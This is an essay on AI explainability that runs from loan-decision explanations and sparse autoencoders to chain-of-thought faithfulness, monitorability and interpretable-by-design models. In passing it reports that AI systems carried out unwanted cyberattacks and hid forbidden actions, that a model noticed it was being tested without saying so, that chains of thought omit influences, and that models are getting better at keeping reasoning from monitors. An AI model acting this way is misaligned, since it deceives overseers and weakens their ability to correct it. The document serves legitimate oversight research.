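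A 10% error rate does not by itself justify rejecting the explanations entirely. Doctors use tests with known error rates, and the bank could do the same if it measured how often its explanations fail. But an average can hide a much higher error rate for some groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the explanation model disagrees with the network on 60 of them and on 40 of the other 900 applicants. Overall agreement is 90%, but it is only 40% for self-employed applicants and about 96% for everyone else. If the bank looked only at the overall figure, it would overestimate how reliable its explanations are for self-employed applicants.

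Rudin also concedes that explanations have a use. She argues that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed that the chest X-ray network had learned to read the word "portable". An explanation that is usually right can help an engineer looking for faults, who can test each suspicion, but an applicant who receives one letter from the bank cannot test the explanation in it.

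### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affected a network's output. Rudin objected that such a map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them, and that researchers tended to publish maps only for images the network had labelled correctly.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of saliency map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes its computation should change a lot. Some kinds did, but others, including the popular guided backpropagation, barely changed even after the team randomised the upper layers, and looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. People probably found these maps convincing because they traced the object's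 outline, but the maps would have done that for almost any network.

For tabular data, the two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works like the explanation program in the loan example. It changes the applicant's details at random and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the variations closest to the applicant most heavily. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between the applicant's output and the average output among the inputs. If the average is 0.55 and the applicant gets 0.31, SHAP might assign +0.05 to the job, +0.04 to the debts and −0.33 to the missed payments, which add up to the difference of −0.24.

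David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that tiny changes to an input could alter LIME and SHAP explanations considerably while hardly changing the prediction. Two nearly identical applicants with the same score could receive different reasons. Sometimes this happens because the slope of the network's output can change sharply between similar cases. LIME also relies on random samples, so two runs can give different weights for the same applicant.

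An explanation can mislead even when its values add up to the correct total. Suppose a network lowers an applicant's score by 0.30 only when high debts and missed payments occur together. With an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, SHAP assigns −0.15 to each. The applicant may conclude that clearing the debts would raise the score by 0.15, when doing so would raise it by 0.30.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

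In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer found a way to measure how much an explanation conveys. They reasoned that if an explanation correctly describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they sorted the values of each input into 20 groups, averaged SHAP's contributions within each group, and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added the values. They fitted only a constant, so the accuracy of these predictions could not come from further training.

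They tried this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black-box model. Besides SHAP and LIME, they included partial dependence and accumulated local effects. Partial dependence sets one input to the same value in every case and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects adds up the effects on the predictions of small changes to an input, using only cases already near each value. The AUC figures below cover the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and the last column covers all 13.

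| Predictor | AUC on real outcomes | Share of variation in the black box's predictions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 | 71% |
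| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

Selbæk and Hammer respond to Rudin by name. A predictor built only from SHAP explanations comes within 0.022 of the black box and 0.005 of the additive model. They conclude that a bank can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown, but they say this doesn't settle questions such as whether an applicant can contest a decision.

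The AUC column makes the explanations look better than they are. An ordinary linear model, built without any explanations, beats two of the four rebuilt predictors, which suggests that much of the signal in these tables is simple enough for almost any reasonable summary to capture. The last column is a closer measure of faithfulness, and there even SHAP leaves a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained. Much of that fifth probably comes from interactions between variables, which are probably also why the black box beats the additive model. A bank that chose the network for its extra accuracy would be sending out explanations that omit most of what produced that gain.

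The averages also leave out the worst case. Selbæk and Hammer removed a fourteenth dataset because, for one model, the partial dependence rebuild was far worse than always guessing the average, and this dominated the results. They disclose and explain the exclusion, but a bank wouldn't know in advance whether its data resembled the 13 datasets they kept or the one they dropped. LIME's curves have roughly the right shapes but are too flat, and rescaling them raises its figure from 54% to 76%.

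The researchers' most awkward finding challenges the reply that an explanation's error can be measured. They deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality measures scored the intact versions higher. Three did at least 95% of the time. Two common measures, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, did so only 32% and 35% of the time, worse than chance. The sixth worked when the damage was random noise but failed when the researchers shuffled a curve's values among the wrong inputs. A bank that picked the wrong measure would have selected worse explanations.

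Explanations can also mislead because of how ordinary software stores them. When LIME explains a predicted quantity, its standard program stores the results under two labels. Selbæk and Hammer found that the more obvious label holds the results with every sign reversed. A bank that used those results would tell applicants that missed payments had helped their applications.

Rudin's conclusion that post-hoc explanations should not be trusted has not held on tabular data, because their error can be measured and is sometimes small. But the warning behind it still applies, because different methods routinely disagree about which inputs drove a prediction. An applicant who receives a letter with one reason in it cannot tell from the letter that the methods disagree.

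### Extracting features from a language model

SHAP is useful for explaining a loan decision because the inputs, such as missed payments, already mean something to people. A language model's inputs are pieces of words, and knowing which ones were influential reveals little about how the model got from a question to an answer. Researchers therefore turned to the activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes between input and output.

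Individual neurons turned out to be poor units for interpreting a network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, and how those features vary with context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

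A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to pull those features apart. It turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. If x is the activation, the strength of feature f is:

a_f = max(0, x · e_f + c_f)

Here e_f is the direction in which the autoencoder looks for the feature, and c_f is usually negative, so that weak matches count as zero. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses the same formula for transcoders, a close relative that imitates a part of the network instead of copying its activations. The rebuilt activation adds up one direction u_f for each active feature:

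x̂ = b + Σ a_f u_f

A common version of the training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ a_f. The first term penalises poor copies, and the second penalises using many features at once.

For example, suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 1), and the autoencoder has three features with c = −1. A "bridge" feature with input direction (1, 0) has strength 3 − 1 = 2. A "San Francisco" feature with input direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6. A "cat" feature with input direction (0, 1) has strength 1 − 1 = 0. If the first two features have output directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and b is zero, the rebuilt activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.5, 0.5) = (2.8, 0.8). A reader can describe the activation as "bridge, San Francisco", but that description misses 0.2 in each number. The names are also guesses, because the autoencoder supplies only directions and researchers label each one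 by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The method worked on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the team raised its activation far above the normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a plausible label because the researchers changed the feature and the model's behaviour changed too.

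The copies, however, were far from exact. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features were active on the sample the team checked. When OpenAI researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by a 16-million-feature autoencoder, it performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. The small errors in the copy therefore accounted for a good deal of GPT-4's capability, much as the interactions missing from a SHAP curve account for much of a black box's advantage on tabular data. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) treat this as a limitation that sparse autoencoders share with LIME and SHAP, because all of them approximate the model's computation. Changing a component and observing the effect is more faithful, they note, but yields many tiny findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

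### The retreat from a full account

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a report listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which turn a model's activations into features that are easier to read. A simple classifier trained directly on the activations did better than classifiers limited to the SAE features, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training data.

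In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where it could measure progress.

Better autoencoders would not have removed the difficulty entirely. Turner and colleagues argue that even a perfect set of features would have to pass information through channels with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Many of the calculated connections between features would then look important but do nothing useful. Anthropic had earlier found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Anyone trying to understand the network from its connections would have to work out which ones it uses.

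Cammarata disputes this diagnosis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and blames the tangled neurons on ordinary design faults in an early image network called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to would still not explain how billions of them produce an answer. If the hypothesis is right, though, some of the error in the autoencoders was avoidable, because researchers could have studied the neurons directly.

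Anthropic changed its interpretability priorities a year after Google DeepMind did. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now prioritizes work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

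The team also changed its aim because Claude and other systems had carried out unwanted cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why the systems made particular decisions. Lindsey also worried that models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change did not make sparse autoencoders useless. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) had still called them a valuable tool.

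### Turning activations into sentences

The translation method that Anthropic published in May 2026 combines two copies of a language model. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the pair a natural language autoencoder. It passes the activation through text, whereas a sparse autoencoder passes it through a list of features.

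The new descriptions are appealing because anyone can read them. Sparse autoencoders taught researchers a great deal, but their output has to be interpreted, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes recognized it was being tested without mentioning it. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, this happened on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified.

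Selbæk and Hammer test explanations by rebuilding a model's predictions from them. Natural language autoencoders are trained on a similar test, which rebuilds activations instead of predictions. This creates a new risk that the two networks, which train together, could settle on wording that helps one of them rebuild the activation but is false when read as ordinary English. Similarly, a rule based on race can reproduce the outputs of a model that never uses race. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. They found that the descriptions still became more informative during training in all three models they tested, and that the method helped automated investigators find the faults in a deliberately misaligned model.

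The descriptions can still contain false claims, and they vary with the layer the method examines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nobody can guarantee that these explanations are faithful, so it is sensible to use them to decide where to investigate and to confirm the findings by other means.

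### When the model writes its own reasons

Few forecasters in 2018 expected a kind of transparency to come from models becoming more capable. Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, so developers had a reason unrelated to oversight to encourage it. The chain of thought also gave people something to read that looked like the model's reasons, contrary to what the supposed trade-off between transparency and capability implied.

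A chain of thought isn't quite a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it as working memory. If a sum is too long for the model to do in one pass, the written steps are part of the computation. But the model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer. A bank's language model might write a careful paragraph about an applicant's debts and income when a remark in the loan officer's note had already determined its answer.

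In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates at first, but they soon levelled off. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

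A test without planted hints gave very different results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, each time with a plausible argument, is probably not answering for the reasons it gives. The researchers found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

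The same model left out a known influence three times in four on one test and almost never contradicted itself on the other. These results are compatible. Consistent answers show that a model doesn't invent its stated reasons at random, but a consistency test misses any influence that pushes both answers the same way. Chen and colleagues created such an influence and checked whether the model mentioned it. Their figure is more relevant to a bank that wants to know whether an irrelevant remark affected a decision, but it comes from artificial hints and is weak evidence of how often real influences go unmentioned.

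### Harder problems with nothing written down

Researchers have since shifted much of their attention from whether each chain of thought is complete to whether people can catch a system doing something wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A partly unfaithful chain of thought can still help with this, just as an imperfect explanation helped with the X-ray network. AISI cautions that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

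*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to argue that these methods could become less effective as AI advanced. The institute then tracked whether this was happening in its tests of models before release. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

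The clearest measurement comes from a test in which the institute gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty for people, not of how long the models took.

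This matters because the best reason to trust a chain of thought was that the model needed it. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, at least some of the real computation has to appear in the text. As models solve harder problems internally, this holds for fewer tasks. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

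The institute also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It did not report how often models leave content out in ordinary use. The mathematics results also do not show that GPT-6 Astra leaves out more than its predecessors when it does write out its reasoning. Repeating Chen and colleagues' hint test on the newer models would test this more directly.

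The 40-minute figure is still discouraging for the bank, because a loan officer can weigh three facts about an applicant in much less time. If lending decisions resemble mathematics problems in this respect, a model of late 2026 could reach its decision before writing anything, and the explanation it then wrote would need the same checks as any other.

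## What it costs to build a neural network that is interpretable by design

If the bank has to check every explanation anyway, it might prefer a network whose own computation its staff can partly read. Researchers have built several such networks since 2018. None is fully readable, so it matters which part of each design people can follow and what drawbacks the change brought.

For image classifiers, researchers measured how much accuracy an interpretable design lost. For language models, they usually measure how much extra computation it needs, because more training can often make up for a less efficient design. This interpretability tax is expressed here as a multiple, so a tax of 10 means that an interpretable model takes ten times as much computation as an ordinary one to train to the same level.

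### Prototypes and named concepts in image models

Rudin's group made an early attempt with ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues described in *This Looks Like That* (posted in 2018, published in 2019). To identify a bird, ProtoPNet compares patches of the photograph with patches from its training images, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. A person can see that a photograph scored highly as a sparrow because its wing resembled the wing in a particular training image, but not why the network treats the two wings as alike. The team adapted existing networks to this design and tested them on 200 species. The adapted networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary versions, and the two oldest were more accurate.

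Pang Wei Koh and colleagues took another approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck is a layer that represents the input as concepts people have named. To identify birds, the first part of the network predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the second part chose a species from those predictions alone. An expert could correct a wrong wing colour, and the second part would then recompute the species.

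An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly. The bottleneck model identified 76.0% with its two parts trained separately and 80.1% with them trained together. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The X-ray concepts were signs radiologists already use to grade arthritis, so the result resembles the ties on credit data.

Joint training may have gained some of its accuracy by making the model less interpretable. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept scores can carry information nobody labelled, a problem called leakage. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.93 for "yellow wing" both mean yes, but the second part of the network can learn to treat them differently, perhaps as a code for the shape of the beak. In a bank's model, a score for "stable employment" could carry information about the applicant's sex in the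 same way, and a loan officer who saw a sensible concept and a correct sum would still misunderstand the decision.

### Setting almost every weight to zero

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers took on the more ambitious goal of making individual connections readable. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, starting with nearly all the weights and gradually keeping fewer.

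The models learned to write Python code. The team gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the team searched for as many parts of the model as it could freeze at their average values while keeping the error low. The remaining parts form a circuit, a small group of connected components that can do the task by itself. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

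The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model writes.

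This is a complete account of how the model does the task, which neither a SHAP value nor a sparse autoencoder provides. The model uses another circuit to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause an error, and it did. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

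Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the tasks were among the simplest. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several components that also did other work. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

Sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on the units built for such blocks and about 60 trillion on its other units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because wiring for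 arbitrary connections takes up space. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

In their experiments, setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, as DARPA's chart would suggest. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, so a larger model could ease the trade-off. Nobody knows how far that continues, because the method had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

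### A dictionary the chip can calculate

The ParityTransformer, from July 2026, has dense weights but sparse activations. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on a finished model, leave doubt about whether the model uses the features they find. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) build a similar step into the model during training. Just before each layer's MLP, the block of neurons that does much of a transformer's processing, the model must express its activation as a small number of features from a very large dictionary. The MLP receives only those features, so it cannot use any others.

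Storing a huge dictionary at every layer would normally use too much memory. The ParityTransformer avoids this by calculating each feature's direction from the feature's number. For example, suppose activations have four coordinates, each calculated from certain binary digits of the number, counting from the right. The first coordinate uses digit 1, the second uses digit 2, the third uses digits 1 and 3, and the fourth uses digits 1, 2 and 3. A coordinate is +½ if its digits include an even number of ones and −½ if they include an odd number.

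- Feature 5 is 101 in binary. The counts are 1, 0, 2 and 2, so its direction is (−½, +½, +½, +½).
- Feature 3 is 011. The counts are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so its direction is (−½, −½, −½, +½).

Multiplying the two directions coordinate by coordinate and adding the products gives ¼ − ¼ − ¼ + ¼ = 0, so they are at right angles and do not interfere. In the larger real model, which has 2,048 coordinates, the overlap between any two features is at most about 0.04, where 1 means identical. Researchers still have to label the features from examples.

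The ParityTransformer's features are good for controlling the model. In three standard tests, changing its answer took fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. But the features were harder to describe, even though they are part of the model's computation. On a benchmark that measures how well automatically written descriptions fit the features, the ParityTransformer scored 0.80, against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The attention heads remain opaque. When Mack and colleagues tried the bottleneck on them, the loss was similar but the features were less interpretable.

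At 1.3 billion parameters, the ParityTransformer reportedly takes 8 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary model, but the measurements suggest that this range covers two model sizes. With 1.3 billion parameters, it needed 6.7 times as many tokens as the ordinary model and took 1.22 times as long per token, or about 8 times as long overall. With 205 million parameters, the figures were 9.4 and 1.47, or about 14 times as long overall.

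The tax was therefore lower for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also favors the ParityTransformer, because the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model stopped training after 3 billion tokens, about two per parameter, whereas an efficient training run would use around 20 per parameter. A smaller ordinary model trained for longer could probably have reached the same loss with less computation, which would make the tax higher than 8.

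### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs made a much larger claim in August 2026 with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Julius Adebayo, who supervised the project, had shown in 2018 tests that some saliency maps barely depended on what a network had learned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) responds to that kind of failure by building the explanation into training. It extends the concept bottleneck from 112 bird attributes to tens of thousands of ideas found in ordinary text.

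Building the network first required a list of concepts. A language model from the French company Mistral wrote descriptive tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, from broad subjects to narrow techniques, along with a small number for qualities such as tone. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared in each of about 11 billion training passages.

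The concept layer sits between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores possible words. It splits the transformer's final activation, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, the ones in the library. The second part, u, is a weighted sum for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model finds for itself during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The score for a word y is the product of h with that word's own direction, w, so it splits the same way:

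score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

Suppose the bank's model is about to write "refuse". In this invented example, the known concept "loan default" adds 2.1 to the word's score, "formal correspondence" adds 0.3, unknown concepts add 0.8 and the residual adds 0.4, for a total of 3.6. These contributions add up exactly to the model's score, whereas a SHAP curve only approximates the model. The bank can also weaken "loan default" and see what the model writes instead. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

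The 32-layer transformer that produces h is as opaque as any other. The bank can see that "loan default" contributed to the refusal, but not whether the model counted the missed payments correctly or mistook a bank transfer for a missed payment. The hybrid lending system had the same weakness. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say their guarantee covers particular questions about the output, not every neuron.

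The residual, ε, is the most important detail for judging how much the layer reduces performance. It is defined as whatever k and u leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original activation, h. Unlike a bottleneck, the layer therefore removes nothing from the activation in the finished model, which helps explain why it has little effect on performance.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a smaller model so that everything had to pass through the concepts. The loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-way multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%. A strict bottleneck therefore hurt performance considerably even at that size. They kept the residual, and Steerling's small drop in performance depends on this channel, which the concepts don't explain.

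### How readable are the concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's output scores, rising to 89.3% after they trained it to follow instructions. In the "refuse" example, the same calculation gives (2.4 + 0.8) / 3.6, or 89%. But the calculation counts unknown concepts as well as known ones, so a model could score highly while relying mostly on directions that nobody had named in advance.

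Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5 on another measure, which rates how well the words that a concept promotes match its label. The score came from the same Mistral model that had written the original tags and named the clusters, so a weakness in that model could affect both the labels and the score. All four of the main interpretability measures are the builders' own, and they do not show whether a loan officer could use the concepts to catch a bad decision.

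A small human study provides a more independent check. Nine participants looked at lists of words associated with 100 concepts. They found a recognisable idea in the words in 55% of responses and no recognisable idea in 17%, and most of the rest were borderline. For 34 concepts, participants then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and other participants' names 3.50, while names taken from related but wrong concepts scored below 3. The labels therefore usually make sense when the concept does, though the study tested concepts in the library and not explanations of Steerling's answers.

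Controlling the model through its concepts works about as well as naming the concept in the prompt. The team asked a language model to grade passages on how strongly they expressed a chosen concept and how well they read, then combined the grades into a score out of 2. Adding the concept's direction inside the finished model scored 1.15, while naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 on an earlier version. The internal method could still be useful where a prompt fails, for example in suppressing a topic.

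### Is the cost small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues' central claim is that the concept layer adds a small, fixed offset to the scaling law instead of a penalty that grows with the model. They trained small models of two types. Autoregressive models write one token after another, as most language models do. Diffusion models, like Steerling, fill in blanked-out tokens, in this case in blocks of 64. The team trained each type with and without the concept layer and fitted the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation, C, to a power law:

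L = a × C^α

They fitted a separate formula to estimate the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters.

| Model type | Exponent α | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concept layer | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concept layer | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

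The offset is the change in the exponent, for example from −0.060 to −0.070. Each type of model gets one exponent for the whole range of sizes, so the method assumes a fixed offset and cannot test whether it changes with size.

Models with the concept layer have a different scaling exponent and improve faster as computation grows. Taken literally, the autoregressive results mean that the ratio of the computation the interpretable model needs to the computation an equally good ordinary model needs falls by about 28% each time the ordinary model's computation rises tenfold. Eventually the interpretable model would need less computation than the ordinary one. The estimated loss floors have the same odd implication, because they are lower with the concept layer than without it.

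Madsen and colleagues explain the exponents by noting that the concept library is the same size in every model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. The smallest interpretable models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. This seems more plausible than the idea that accounting for an activation improves a large model that much. The layer's share of the parameters keeps falling as models grow, which is encouraging, but the small models are a poor guide to how much performance large models lose by being interpretable.

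The experiment's narrow range is another problem. Madsen and colleagues say it spans three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Budgets for models with and without the layer overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the experiment.

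The team checked its forecast at that scale. The formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law had predicted 2.25, which was much further off. The error of 0.11 is a small difference in loss, but on a rough reading of the fitted curve, lowering the loss by that much would take about three times the computation. More importantly, the check only tests whether interpretable models improve predictably. To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, someone would have to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without it, and the comparison includes no such model.

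### Steerling against its peers

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with published models of similar size. They say it performs within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The scores below are averages over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
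| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling scores about 11% below the six other base models' average of 57.8, which is close to the claim. That average includes Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, which date from 2023. Steerling is 10 points behind LLaDA, the other diffusion model, and almost 16 points behind OLMo 2. Among the instruction-following versions, which are closer to what a bank would use, Steerling scores 26% below the average of the other five.

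These gaps don't measure the interpretability tax either. Steerling's peers had more computation, and most of their scores were reported by their own developers, who may have used different test procedures. Steerling's developers also made mistakes unrelated to the concept layer. They hid too much of the text late in training, which reduced scores on a test of general knowledge, and included too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired some of the damage. But they also had two or three more years of published research to draw on than the developers of the oldest models in the table.

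Steerling shows that a team can train a useful 8-billion-parameter model with a readable final step, which few people had attempted at that size. Whether the readable step required 5% or 300% more computation is unresolved. The two designs that restrict the computation itself were less accurate than conventional models given the same amount of computation, contrary to the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy.

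### From a tax to a delay

If training keeps getting more efficient, an interpretable network that needs extra computation can still reach a given level of performance, only later. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months, based on models from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months.

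If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the computation needed for a given level falls by a factor of gᵗ after t years. An interpretable model then costs what the ordinary original did once gᵗ equals the tax. Solving for t gives the delay:

lag = ln(tax) / ln(g)

If an interpretable design needs 10 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and efficiency improves by a factor of 2.83 a year, the lag is ln(10) / ln(2.83) = 2.30 / 1.04, or 2.2 years. The last column subtracts the central estimate of the lag from December 2026. An interpretable model built that month could match ordinary models from the resulting date, using the same amount of computation as they did.

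| Tax | Lag | Lag across the 95% interval | Ordinary models matched in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 years | 1.4 to 3.9 years | Autumn 2024 |
| 100 | 4.4 years | 2.8 to 7.8 years | Summer 2022 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 years | 4.2 to 11.6 years | Spring 2020 |

An interpretable design that needs ten times the compute sets its developer back to about the time of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Needing a hundred times the compute sets the developer back to a few months before ChatGPT, and a thousand times to just before GPT-3. The ParityTransformer's measured multiples of 8 and 14 correspond to setbacks of 2.0 and 2.5 years. These comparisons hold only if the design still works at the larger size, which Gao and colleagues doubt for theirs.

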